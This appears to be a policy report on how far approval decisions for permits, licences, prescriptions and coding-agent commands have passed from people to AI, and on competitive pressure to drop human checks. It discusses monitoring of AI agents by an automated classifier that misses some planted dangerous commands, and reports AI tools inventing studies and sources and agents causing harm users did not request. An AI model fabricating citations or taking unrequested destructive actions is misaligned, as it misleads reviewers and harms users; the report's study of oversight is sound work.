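Later audit of a sample works well for common errors. Suppose an AI system gets 1% of its decisions wrong and an auditor recognises every error she sees. The chance that one random check finds nothing is 0.99, so the chance that *n* checks find nothing is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that number has to fall to 0.05:

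*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 checks. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation. If she recognises only 60% of the errors, she needs about 500. The number of checks is nearly the same for ten thousand decisions as for ten million, so the share she must check falls as the number of decisions grows.

Regular audits are also good for finding faults that stay in place. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one year but 69% over three. Waiting three years may be acceptable for a leaky valve that does little damage.

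Sampling fails for rare disasters. To be reasonably sure of catching an error that would destroy one factory in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 checks, which is roughly the number of manufacturing sites in the United States. Inspecting many copies of one design doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor who misses a hidden flaw in the first copy will probably miss it in the rest. An ordinary sample is also unlikely to include the unusual conditions that cause disasters. Most flights of the 737 MAX would have looked normal to an auditor, because the dangerous software did harm only when a sensor failed. Engineers can learn much more by simulating a sensor failure.

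### How Utah loosens review in stages

Utah is testing a way to move from prior review to sampling step by step. In October 2026 it began to let an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, at prices from $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

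1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its prescriptions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

The year-long pilot is also limited to adults without severe acne, and the system can't prescribe pills. It chooses from treatments that people approved in advance. The wrong cream will usually irritate the patient's skin, and the patient can stop using it. This is a good candidate for less review under the decision rule, because the harm is mostly small and reversible, while seeing a doctor can take weeks.

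The first stage is too short to reveal much about rare errors. If the system made a particular mistake in 1% of cases, 100 checks would have a 63% chance of including one. For a mistake that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chance is only 10%, rising to 45% after 600 patients. Those odds are tolerable if the harm is skin irritation, but much less so if the mistake is, say, prescribing a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

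Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Some of the recommendations they disagreed with may still have been right, since doctors also disagree with each other. And a doctor who sees the system's answer first may simply accept it, as many of the radiologists did, so some of the recommendations they agreed with may have been wrong. The figure would be more convincing if the doctors had chosen a treatment before they saw the system's choice.

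Azevedo describes a related problem he calls masking. If an AI system is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, patients receive the right treatment 90% of the time. A regulator who looked only at the 90% might decide the reviewers were no longer needed, and without them accuracy would fall to 67%. Before loosening review, the state should check how often the system's original recommendations were right.

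Utah has kept liability in place while it relaxes review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm. But the agreement can waive only state rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

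#### A dispute over an earlier pilot

An earlier Utah pilot shows that even a careful loosening of human review can be contentious. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported. A doctor has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

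Checking 250 renewals gives a 92% chance of seeing an error that occurs 1% of the time, but only a 22% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000. Sampling is also slow to catch new errors. If a software update introduced a 1% error, about 3,000 renewals would go through before the doctors had a 95% chance of sampling a wrong one. By then, about 30 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

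In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were getting the normal standard of care. It also pointed out that the system must pass complex cases to a doctor and cannot handle controlled substances or change treatment plans.

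That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's main worry was about later stages, when the system would act without a doctor's approval. After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and had not heard of any serious harm, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers, however, had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages. Keeping the pilot in its first stage was therefore sensible, since the main drawback of learning more there was the doctors' time it took.

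Regulators could use the same stages for some factory approvals. An office that sees hundreds of drainage plans for identical robot factories could start by checking every plan before construction, then move to checking after construction, and eventually check only a sample. It would soon learn how often the plans go wrong, and it could order repairs. Applications for solvent tanks above drinking water should stay in the first stage, because an office might see only a few a year, and ten without a problem would be almost no evidence about a 1% risk.

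## How much approval work has already passed to AI?

In the later stages of Utah's acne pilot, an AI system makes the decision itself. Most approval work has not gone that far. AI can take over four different amounts of it:

1. AI prepares the file. It writes the application, or checks that nothing is missing.
2. AI drafts the finding. It writes part of the reviewer's assessment, which a person then edits.
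3. AI recommends and a person signs.
4. AI decides, and the approval takes effect before anyone looks at the case.

Only step 4 is delegation. An office can slide into it from step 3 without announcing anything, if the person signs whatever comes.

### Nuclear licences

In June 2026 Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said that AI was shortening the agency's licensing reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) puts the saving at months. The NRC doesn't appear to have published how much of any saving comes from AI.

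The agency's tools mostly help with steps 1 and 2. NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, an inventory from January 2026, lists only four uses. The two in operation are an office assistant from Microsoft and SimplifAI, a chatbot that answers staff questions from the agency's own documents. Sall said in March that most uses were still pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). NRC slides describe another tool, which compares an application with earlier ones and with the questions reviewers asked about them. According to the slides, the tool must always remain an aid with a human in the loop, so engineers still make the safety finding.

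Reviews have become faster, but much of the improvement came too early for these tools to have caused it. Six finished reviews took 99 months in total instead of the planned 122, according to the NRC. Four of the six ended before SimplifAI launched in August 2025, and they account for 10 of the 23 months saved. TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming accounts for another nine, and its safety review had only about four months left when the chatbot launched. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits ordinary process changes with cutting construction-permit reviews by up to eight months. Sall may still be right about reviews in 2026, when the tools were in wider use.

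Applicants can save time too. In a test for the US Department of Energy, a tool from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. The department says a team would normally need four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert who read the chapter considered it a reasonable first draft. However, the tool was poor at distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges, which is a serious weakness in a safety document. If a reactor normally runs at 700°C and must never exceed 850°C, an engineer has to check that the draft doesn't swap the two. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) reports that experts also accepted another AI-written chapter as a first draft.

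Larger numbers are projections. The Department of Energy cites a study suggesting that AI could cut drafting and review time by as much as half. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) projects that a system the NRC has not adopted would cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. He adds that the same method could save the United States almost 1% of GDP. That estimate seems to assume that all of the country's regulatory paperwork, which he says costs $426.5 billion a year, would shrink about as much as the paperwork for a reactor.

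The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) disputes the case for letting language models write nuclear licensing documents. It also warns of a conflict of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centres. Faster drafting could mean more work for the NRC's reviewers, as it has for arXiv's moderators.

### Connecting to the grid

PJM runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States. It uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's sister company Tapestry, to check applications to connect new power plants. An application can run to 6,000 pages, and the tool checks, for example, that it includes proof that the developer controls the land. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article that Google paid for, says such checks normally take weeks but HyperQ does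 them in minutes.

PJM itself has been more cautious, saying in April 2026 that it expected HyperQ to shorten its studies (PJM, 2026). In August it was still evaluating the effect, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). By then it had accepted 715 of 811 applications, and the engineering studies that follow should take one to two years. If HyperQ saved three weeks of an 18-month process, the wait would fall by about 4%.

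A check at step 1 can still get a project rejected. PJM removed the Freshwater Dune project from the same round. In its answer to the developer's complaint, PJM (2026) told the federal energy regulator that it did so because eight deficiencies remained after the developer had had a chance to fix them. The dispute is about paperwork, not AI, but a developer could lose its place if a checking tool wrongly reported a missing document and nobody confirmed the finding.

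Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke Energy, a large utility, are both having success with AI in parts of the connection process. An older, often-quoted time saving at Duke came from moving a set of planning simulations to Amazon's cloud computers, which cut them from six weeks to a few hours, according to Latitude Media's *Inside the Duke and AWS vision of grid planning in the cloud*. Those simulations forecast what the network will need and aren't used to approve power plants.

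At least one utility has reached step 4, if its software supplier is right. DNV's *How a major electric utility more than doubled their interconnection requests processing* describes an unnamed customer that handles about 100 applications a month without staff involvement. The applications are probably for small installations, and the automation may consist of fixed rules.

### Permits that software already issues

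Software was issuing permits before language models became useful. SolarAPP+, an online system from the US energy laboratory NREL, issues permits for rooftop solar panels. An installer enters the design, and the software checks it against the building and electrical codes and immediately issues a permit if it complies. A human inspects every installation afterward instead of reviewing the design beforehand.

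NREL reports more than 70,000 permits in 270 local jurisdictions, and finds that a typical project finishes about 14.5 business days sooner. NREL built the system it measured, and towns that adopt it may differ from those that don't. The evidence is still better than that for most of the AI tools, because it covers the whole project through final inspection.

Plans for whole buildings are harder to reduce to rules. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California arranged for the city and county to use eCheck, an AI tool from Archistar that compares drawings with local codes and flags likely violations. Officials still grant the permit. Rick Caruso, a developer whose foundation helped pay for the tool, predicted that it could cut the process from weeks or months to hours or days. No independent measurement of the time saved seems to be public.

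In federal environmental reviews, AI has also been used mainly for paperwork. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built tools that search past reviews and sort public comments by subject. An official still has to decide what to do about a comment and sign the final decision.

Shenzhen, China, has gone furthest with automatic approval. In 2018 it introduced *miaopi*, or "approval in seconds", for graduates who wanted to register as residents, and it has since extended the method to hundreds of services, including some business registrations. Like SolarAPP+, the system mainly applies fixed rules. It compares an application with government databases and approves it if every condition matches. Approving a chemical plant is very different from registering a company this way, because someone has to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

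Shenzhen uses its newer AI systems for more modest tasks. In February 2025 its Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, mainly to draft and check documents and route residents' requests. The district gave each one a human "guardian" who is responsible for its work. Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026) reports that the city's intermediate court is piloting AI throughout the trial process, but describes the AI's role there as assistance too.

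### What people do when an AI keeps asking

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer, provide the best data on how people handle frequent approval requests. They have traditionally asked for permission before running a command that might do damage. The average user of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, spends 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's study of about 235,000 people, so users get many requests.

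Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Almost half of command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything.

In August 2026 Anthropic's agent stopped asking users for approval by default on individual and team plans. In the new "auto mode", an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. This is step 4, with one AI system approving another's actions.

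Anthropic tested the change on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers did worse as they tired, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 requests.

A second check by these testers would have added little. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 89.6%. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at stake, and a developer guarding a real customer database would probably be more careful.

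Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also sells the product. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode beats constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

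The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. This suggests that people read a request when it is rare and covers something they care about. The figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some of the rejections must be matters of taste.

Much less is known about AI approvals elsewhere in private industry. Xinhua reports that the carmaker BYD inspects batteries with AI cameras that are 99.8% accurate at detecting defects. That figure alone doesn't show how well the system works, because if one battery in 1,000 is defective, a camera that passes every battery is right 99.9% of the time. Judging the system would require knowing how many defective batteries it passes and whether a person looks at the doubtful ones.

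In a 2021 pilot, Walmart let a chatbot negotiate with some of its smaller suppliers within limits its buyers had set. The chatbot reached a deal with about two-thirds of them. The law still requires a licensed engineer's seal on engineering drawings, which formally keeps AI at step 3 or below. Nobody seems to have published data on how closely engineers check AI-assisted drawings before sealing them.

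### Invented studies and cancelled debts

When AI drafts a document, checking it can use up much of the time saved. In May 2025 an official at the US Food and Drug Administration said a new AI tool did review tasks in minutes that had taken him three days. Two months later, CNN reported that staff had found the agency's AI assistant, Elsa, making up studies. A reviewer who has to look up every citation saves far less time than the official's comparison suggests. The agency kept the tool and said using it was voluntary.

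In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 after an academic found made-up sources and an invented court quotation in the firm's report. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare claimants, and neither Deloitte nor the department had caught the errors.

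The most damaging reversal involved simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" system compared welfare claims with annual tax records and assumed people had earned their income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits while unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those without work. The government had largely removed the staff who had checked such cases. In 2019 it conceded in court that averaging income this way was unlawful, and it later repaid or cancelled most of the debts, which came to more than A$1.7 billion for over 400,000 people.

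Robodebt reached step 4 with a bad rule, and each victim had to prove the rule wrong in their own case. An automatic system that only grants permits is safer for applicants, because it can send every doubtful case to a person, but not for neighbours, who would be harmed by a permit granted by mistake and might never hear about it.

### When the law requires a person

European law goes furthest in requiring human decisions, but it leaves large gaps for factories. Under the EU's data protection law, people can generally refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover explicit consent, some contracts and cases that a specific law authorises. The right belongs to individuals, so a company can't use it when a computer refuses its factory permit.

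European regulators say this law requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who really considers the case, so a signature alone isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. An office at step 3 whose staff nearly always follow the AI may therefore count as step 4 under the law.

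Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign people with the training and authority to oversee them. An operator who watches a system and can stop it may be enough, because Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For most uses of remote biometric identification, however, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

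The Act's high-risk list includes hiring, welfare benefits and safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, but not building or environmental permits. A system that only prepares a file for someone else's assessment is also usually exempt from the high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

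Under Germany's administrative law, an authority may fully automate a permit decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. That would allow automated solar permitting like SolarAPP+, but not an automatic ruling on whether a solvent plant suits its surroundings.

The United States has no general law of this kind. White House guidance from April 2025 requires federal agencies to keep human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with serious effects. However, an agency's AI chief can waive the requirement. Narrower laws, such as licensing rules for engineers, still reserve particular approvals for people.

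### Where the final decision has moved

| Approval | Furthest step | Time saved | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence, applicant's side | 1 | 4 to 6 weeks cut to a day, for one draft chapter | US energy department, which ran the test |
| Reactor licence, regulator's side | 2 | "Months" | An NRC official |
| Power plants joining PJM's grid | 1 | Not yet measured | PJM is evaluating it |
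| Los Angeles building plans | 1 | Not yet measured | |
| Rooftop solar permits | 4, by fixed rules | 14.5 business days | NREL, which built the system |
| Routine services in Shenzhen | 4, mainly by fixed rules | Approval within seconds | The city |
| Coding agents' commands | 4, by AI | Users in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes | Anthropic, which sells the agent |

People have handed over the final decision in two kinds of case. In the first, a legislature or agency had already written requirements precise enough for a computer to apply. In the second, approval requests came so often that most users had stopped reading them, and the decision passed to AI even though a bad command can destroy a company's data.

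The main approvals for a large factory are few and require judgement, and people outside the company bear much of the risk. So far, AI has been used only for the paperwork, and every figure for the time it saves comes from someone who built, bought or promoted the tool.

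## How strongly does competition push towards letting AI approve?

A government or company might give up human approval because a rival has done so, even if it would prefer to keep it. The strength of that pressure depends mostly on how much the rival gains by going faster and on who bears the harm when unchecked decisions go wrong.

### What a shorter wait is worth after five years

Two hypothetical economies start at the same size, and each could grow at a rate of 0.71 a year if nobody had to approve anything. New capital waits six months for approval in one and two years in the other. By the delay formula used earlier, they grow at rates of about 0.54 and 0.35. After *t* years, the faster economy is e^(0.19 × *t*) times as large as the slower one. The table and the other growth gaps below are this report's own calculations.

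| Years | Six-month wait | Two-year wait | Faster economy compared with slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times its starting size | 1.4 times | 1.2 times as large |
| 2 | 2.9 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times as large |
| 5 | 15 times | 5.8 times | 2.6 times as large |
| 10 | 220 times | 33 times | 6.7 times as large |

Even small differences add up. An economy that waited nine months instead of six would be about 22% smaller after five years.

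Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the latecomer then grows just as fast, it stays at a quarter of the leader's size. But when every new factory has to wait longer, the gap widens each year.

These gaps appear only if robots already do most of the work. At today's growth of about 2%, the same difference in waiting time would leave the two economies about 0.3% apart after five years. The calculation also assumes that all new capital stands idle during the wait. If companies spend only a tenth of a factory's cost before approval, the five-year gap shrinks from 2.6 times to about 1.65 times. If both countries have to wait two years for turbines anyway, the one with quicker permits gains nothing.

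People in the slower economy would still be much richer than before, since it would have grown almost sixfold. Falling behind matters mainly if the larger economy can use its size against the smaller one, for example by building more weapons or taking over its export markets.

Trade would narrow the gap in what people can buy, because the slower country could import cheap robots from the faster one. The slower country could also narrow it by copying designs after others have found their flaws. Shared bottlenecks would slow both countries, as the limited world supply of precision gears would slow production of humanoid robots today. But the pressure to keep up is greatest when a government fears war, and such a government is unlikely to rely on buying machines from its rival.

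### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Companies may drop human checks even if no foreign rival threatens them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which Christian Catalini wrote with Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in February 2026, explains why by comparing two costs for each task:

*cost to automate* = *difficulty of the task* / *computing power and knowledge available*

*cost to verify* = *expert's wage* × *time until the result is known* / *expert's experience*

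A company lets AI do a task when automating it costs less than a person would charge. It has an expert check the work only when the check costs less than the company is willing to spend. More computing power lowers the cost of automating but not the cost of a human check.

Suppose a company will spend up to $1,000 on checking a decision, and checking one whose result shows within a week costs $200. In this model, checking a decision whose result takes a year to show costs 52 times as much, or $10,400, so the company leaves it unchecked. If computing power then grows tenfold, AI can make either decision for a tenth of the previous cost, but checking costs the same as before. Catalini, Hui and Wu call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone".

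In the model, the cost of checking a decision rises with the time until its result is known, because whoever vouches for the decision stays responsible until then. That fits a long-term investment better than a steel beam, which an engineer can check in an afternoon even if the building will stand for fifty years. The model therefore probably overstates the cost of checking many factory designs, where load tests or simulations can reveal a bad design much sooner than years of use would.

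Checking could also become more expensive as AI takes over routine work, because junior engineers learn to spot mistakes by doing that work. In the model, experience in the long run is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If routine work provides four-fifths of that time and AI takes over all of it, experience eventually falls to a fifth of its old level. Each check then costs five times as much, unless companies pay for more practice in simulators. Catalini, Hui and Wu cite research finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations. This fits their argument, but it doesn't show that companies will later run short of competent reviewers.

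#### Who bears the harm from unchecked work

The model measures the harm with a simple product:

*bad work that nobody catches* = *work done by AI* × *share not checked* × *share that departs from what people wanted*

If AI does 1,000 units of work, people check 60% of it, and a tenth of the rest is bad, then 40 bad units get through. If AI's work grows to 10,000 units, people can check only 20% of it, and AI is just as reliable as before, then 800 bad units get through. Unnoticed failures grow twentyfold while AI's work grows tenfold.

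The company that deploys the AI keeps the profit from faster work, while customers, neighbours and other companies bear part of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu show that if the company's share of the harm falls towards zero, it checks as little as it can get away with.

The usual case for liability leaves out the fact that checking produces knowledge, such as a record of how a type of robot arm fails, which rivals can often use for free. A company pays for all its checks but gets only part of the benefit, so every company checks too little. Customers who can't distinguish checked work from unchecked work also won't pay more for it, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

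A company could instead have a second AI system do the checking, which gets cheaper as computing does. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that two systems with similar designs and training may share blind spots, so the checker may approve the mistakes it needs to catch. The evidence from coding agents is more encouraging, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But Anthropic planted those commands in the sessions, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes that both the agent and the classifier would miss.

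*Some Simple Economics of AGI* does not test its model against data, and it only sketches the parts about competition, deferring a full treatment to a later version. The argument that companies will check too little when others bear the harm is sound and much older than AI, but the model can't be used to estimate the size of the shortfall.

### When both sides drop a check they would rather keep

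A small game shows how rivals can both end up worse off. Two companies build robot factories, and each earns $10 million a year if both keep human approval. A company that drops approval while its rival keeps it builds faster and takes $5 million of business from the rival. Each company that drops approval also causes accidents that cost an average of $6 million a year, split equally between the two companies, perhaps because customers lose trust in both.

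| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A earns $10m, B earns $10m | A earns $2m, B earns $12m |
| **A drops approval** | A earns $12m, B earns $2m | A earns $4m, B earns $4m |

If B keeps approval, A earns $12 million by dropping it and $10 million by keeping it. If B drops approval, A earns $4 million by dropping it and $2 million by keeping it. A does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop it and earn $4 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

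The temptation to let AI approve grows with the number of rivals. If ten companies shared the accident costs equally, each would bear only $0.6 million of the $6 million it caused.

The result would be different if skipping approval also saved each company $7 million a year in idle capital and staff. Each would then earn $11 million if both dropped approval, more than if both kept it, and only people outside the two companies would have reason to object. This could easily happen in an economy where waiting is very expensive, and an agreement between the companies would not help the outsiders.

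#### What can keep both sides waiting

Suppose the law makes each company pay the whole $6 million for the accidents it causes. If its rival keeps human approval, a company earns $10 million by keeping it too and $9 million by dropping it. If the rival has dropped approval, the company earns $5 million by keeping it and $4 million by dropping it. Both companies therefore keep approval.

Faster growth can undo this. If the business at stake rises from $5 million to $8 million, a company that is the only one to drop approval earns $12 million even after paying for all its accidents. Liability law makes it compensate accident victims, but not a rival that has lost customers. Companies can therefore keep racing even under full liability when much of the reward for speed comes at a competitor's expense.

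**Visible violations.** If each company can see what the other does, A can threaten to drop approval for good as soon as B does. If B cheats, it gains $2 million in the first year and loses $6 million in every later year, which is a bad trade for almost any company. Secrecy makes cheating more attractive, but at an interest rate of 10%, B would have to hide it for about 15 years to profit overall. If money could earn 50% a year elsewhere, as it might in an industrial explosion, four years would be enough.

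An accident can expose a missing check and cost a company far more than it expected, as Boeing found with the 737 MAX. But Boeing still took the risk, so the prospect of disaster doesn't reliably deter people who think it won't happen. The threat of retaliation also won't deter a company if one year of cheating gives it a lead that its rival can never make up.

**Enforceable agreements.** In the original game, a fine of $3 million a year for dropping approval would make keeping it the better choice, whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half the violators, the fine would have to be $6 million. Within one country, a legislature can set such a fine and send inspectors.

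Countries have no legislature above them, but they can control access to their markets. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose that democracies jointly restrict AI services that haven't passed agreed safety checks. A foreign company that skipped the checks would lose customers, which would work much like a fine. The proposal would do less to restrain a country that was building for its own army.

Their model of the international race is less convincing than their model of companies. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, leaving out accidents, and it assumes that safety work slows capability down. A country in this model would therefore cut safety work even if it had no rival, so the result comes as much from leaving out accidents as from competition.

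### Would someone always say yes?

Binder argues that countries could not hold back an automated economy for long. If one American state refused robot factories, companies would build them in the next state, which would collect the profits. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base and could make weapons without workers. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots. The temptation would never fade, because any country that gave in would be vastly richer within a few years.

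This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a review, because a ban gives up all of the growth and a review only some of it. A country can also often shorten the review without removing the human. In the example above, cutting the wait from two years to six months raises growth from 0.35 to 0.54. A country under pressure could make that cut by hiring reviewers and approving standard designs.

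However, a rival that also removed the last six months of human review would grow at 0.71 and be about 2.3 times as large after five years. If review could not be cut much below six months, that gap would be a strong reason to let AI decide.

The best case against this kind of reasoning, Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), predates Binder's essay. According to Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, the claim that countries must relax AI rules to win a race depends on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow developers down a lot, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer overall. In terms of the game, he believes that dropping the checks gains a country much less than $5 million and costs it much more than $3 million, so it would be a mistake even if the rival kept its own checks.

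On the first assumption, Abiri cites a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Rivals can learn from published research, hire each other's staff and download open models.

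Factories are much harder to copy. A company that learns how a rival's robots work still has to build the plants, while the rival builds more. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the case for relaxing AI rules more than it weakens Binder's case about physical production. It does suggest that a country could adopt a rival's better AI designs fairly quickly, which would limit one source of the gap.

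Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is mixed. He reports that a British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Companies that completed the tests also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the scheme may have picked better companies. He accepts that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His examples show that a well-designed review can be quick, but not that a country loses nothing by having one.

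Abiri and Binder differ least on the third assumption. Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards soon hands the same dangerous abilities to its enemies, and may build systems it cannot control. Binder describes what governments will be tempted to do, without claiming that the outcome would be safe, so his prediction could be correct even if Abiri is right about what is wise.

Abiri's account of diplomacy gives some support to Binder's pessimism. He notes that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, bound them only to meet again.

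### Have places lowered their standards to compete before?

The evidence shows that governments watch each other's environmental and labour rules, but it doesn't show a general collapse in standards, despite decades of predictions of a "race to the bottom".

David Konisky studied how strictly American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. In a 2007 paper he found that states responded to both stricter and laxer competitors. In a pure race to the bottom, they would respond only to the laxer ones.

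The evidence on labour standards is somewhat more worrying. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati examined 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and reported in 2013 that when standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law. Human approval could weaken in a similar way. A legislature might keep the requirement while an understaffed office signs whatever its AI system recommends.

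Companies respond to differences in rules. Michael Greenstone calculated in 2002 that American counties under stricter air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to counties under looser ones. Some of those jobs probably moved to the looser counties, so the national loss was smaller. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in a 2017 review, which Abiri cites, that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

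Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cars that met its limits, and other states then adopted similar rules. This works for standards that inspectors can check by testing the product, such as whether an imported robot is safe, but they can't tell from the robot whether its factory was built on a filled-in wetland.

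These studies probably understate the pressure that an industrial explosion would create. Complying with environmental rules has usually been a small part of a factory's costs, and factories have needed to be near workers. If robots did the work, companies could choose sites more freely, and a year's delay would cost them far more. On the other hand, states have mostly competed for factories because of the jobs, and a town would have much less reason to want a factory with no workers.

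### Towns that turn data centres away

Data centres already raise this problem, because they use a lot of land and power but employ few people once they are running. AI companies are competing intensely to build them, yet local resistance has grown. Data Center Watch, a monitoring service run by the company 10a Labs, counted at least 106 American data centres, worth about $198 billion in planned investment, that faced community opposition and were blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 (cited in Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*).

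In November's elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres, including at least 17 complete bans. New Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting development. A September survey by the Pew Research Center found that about three in five Americans would not want a new data centre in their community.

The federal permitting law of December 2026 leaves most of this resistance in place. Liu and colleagues explain that most data centres stand on private land and need approval from state and local authorities rather than federal agencies. The law should speed up the power lines that data centres need, but opponents told the reporters that it could also intensify the backlash. Voters may then push to tighten other approvals.

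Residents' objections give companies a reason to bargain. Amazon has stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about planned projects, and the economist Jacob Hochard expects developers to offer roads, schools or hospital improvements to win local support. A community that can refuse a project can demand benefits in return for accepting it. Such a bargain is often better than a ban or an automatic permit, although paying for a ballpark, for example, doesn't protect people downstream.

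The figure of 106 doesn't measure how much construction the opposition prevented. It combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and some of the developers may have built elsewhere, as Binder would predict. Still, the record of 2026 is evidence against the idea that competition quickly overrides local approval. Many towns have refused these companies, even though they are among the richest in the world and have the federal government's support.

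China also accepts some delay in the technology where it most wants to catch up. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before releasing many generative AI services to the public. Abiri reports that the assessment delayed ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, by about six months. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

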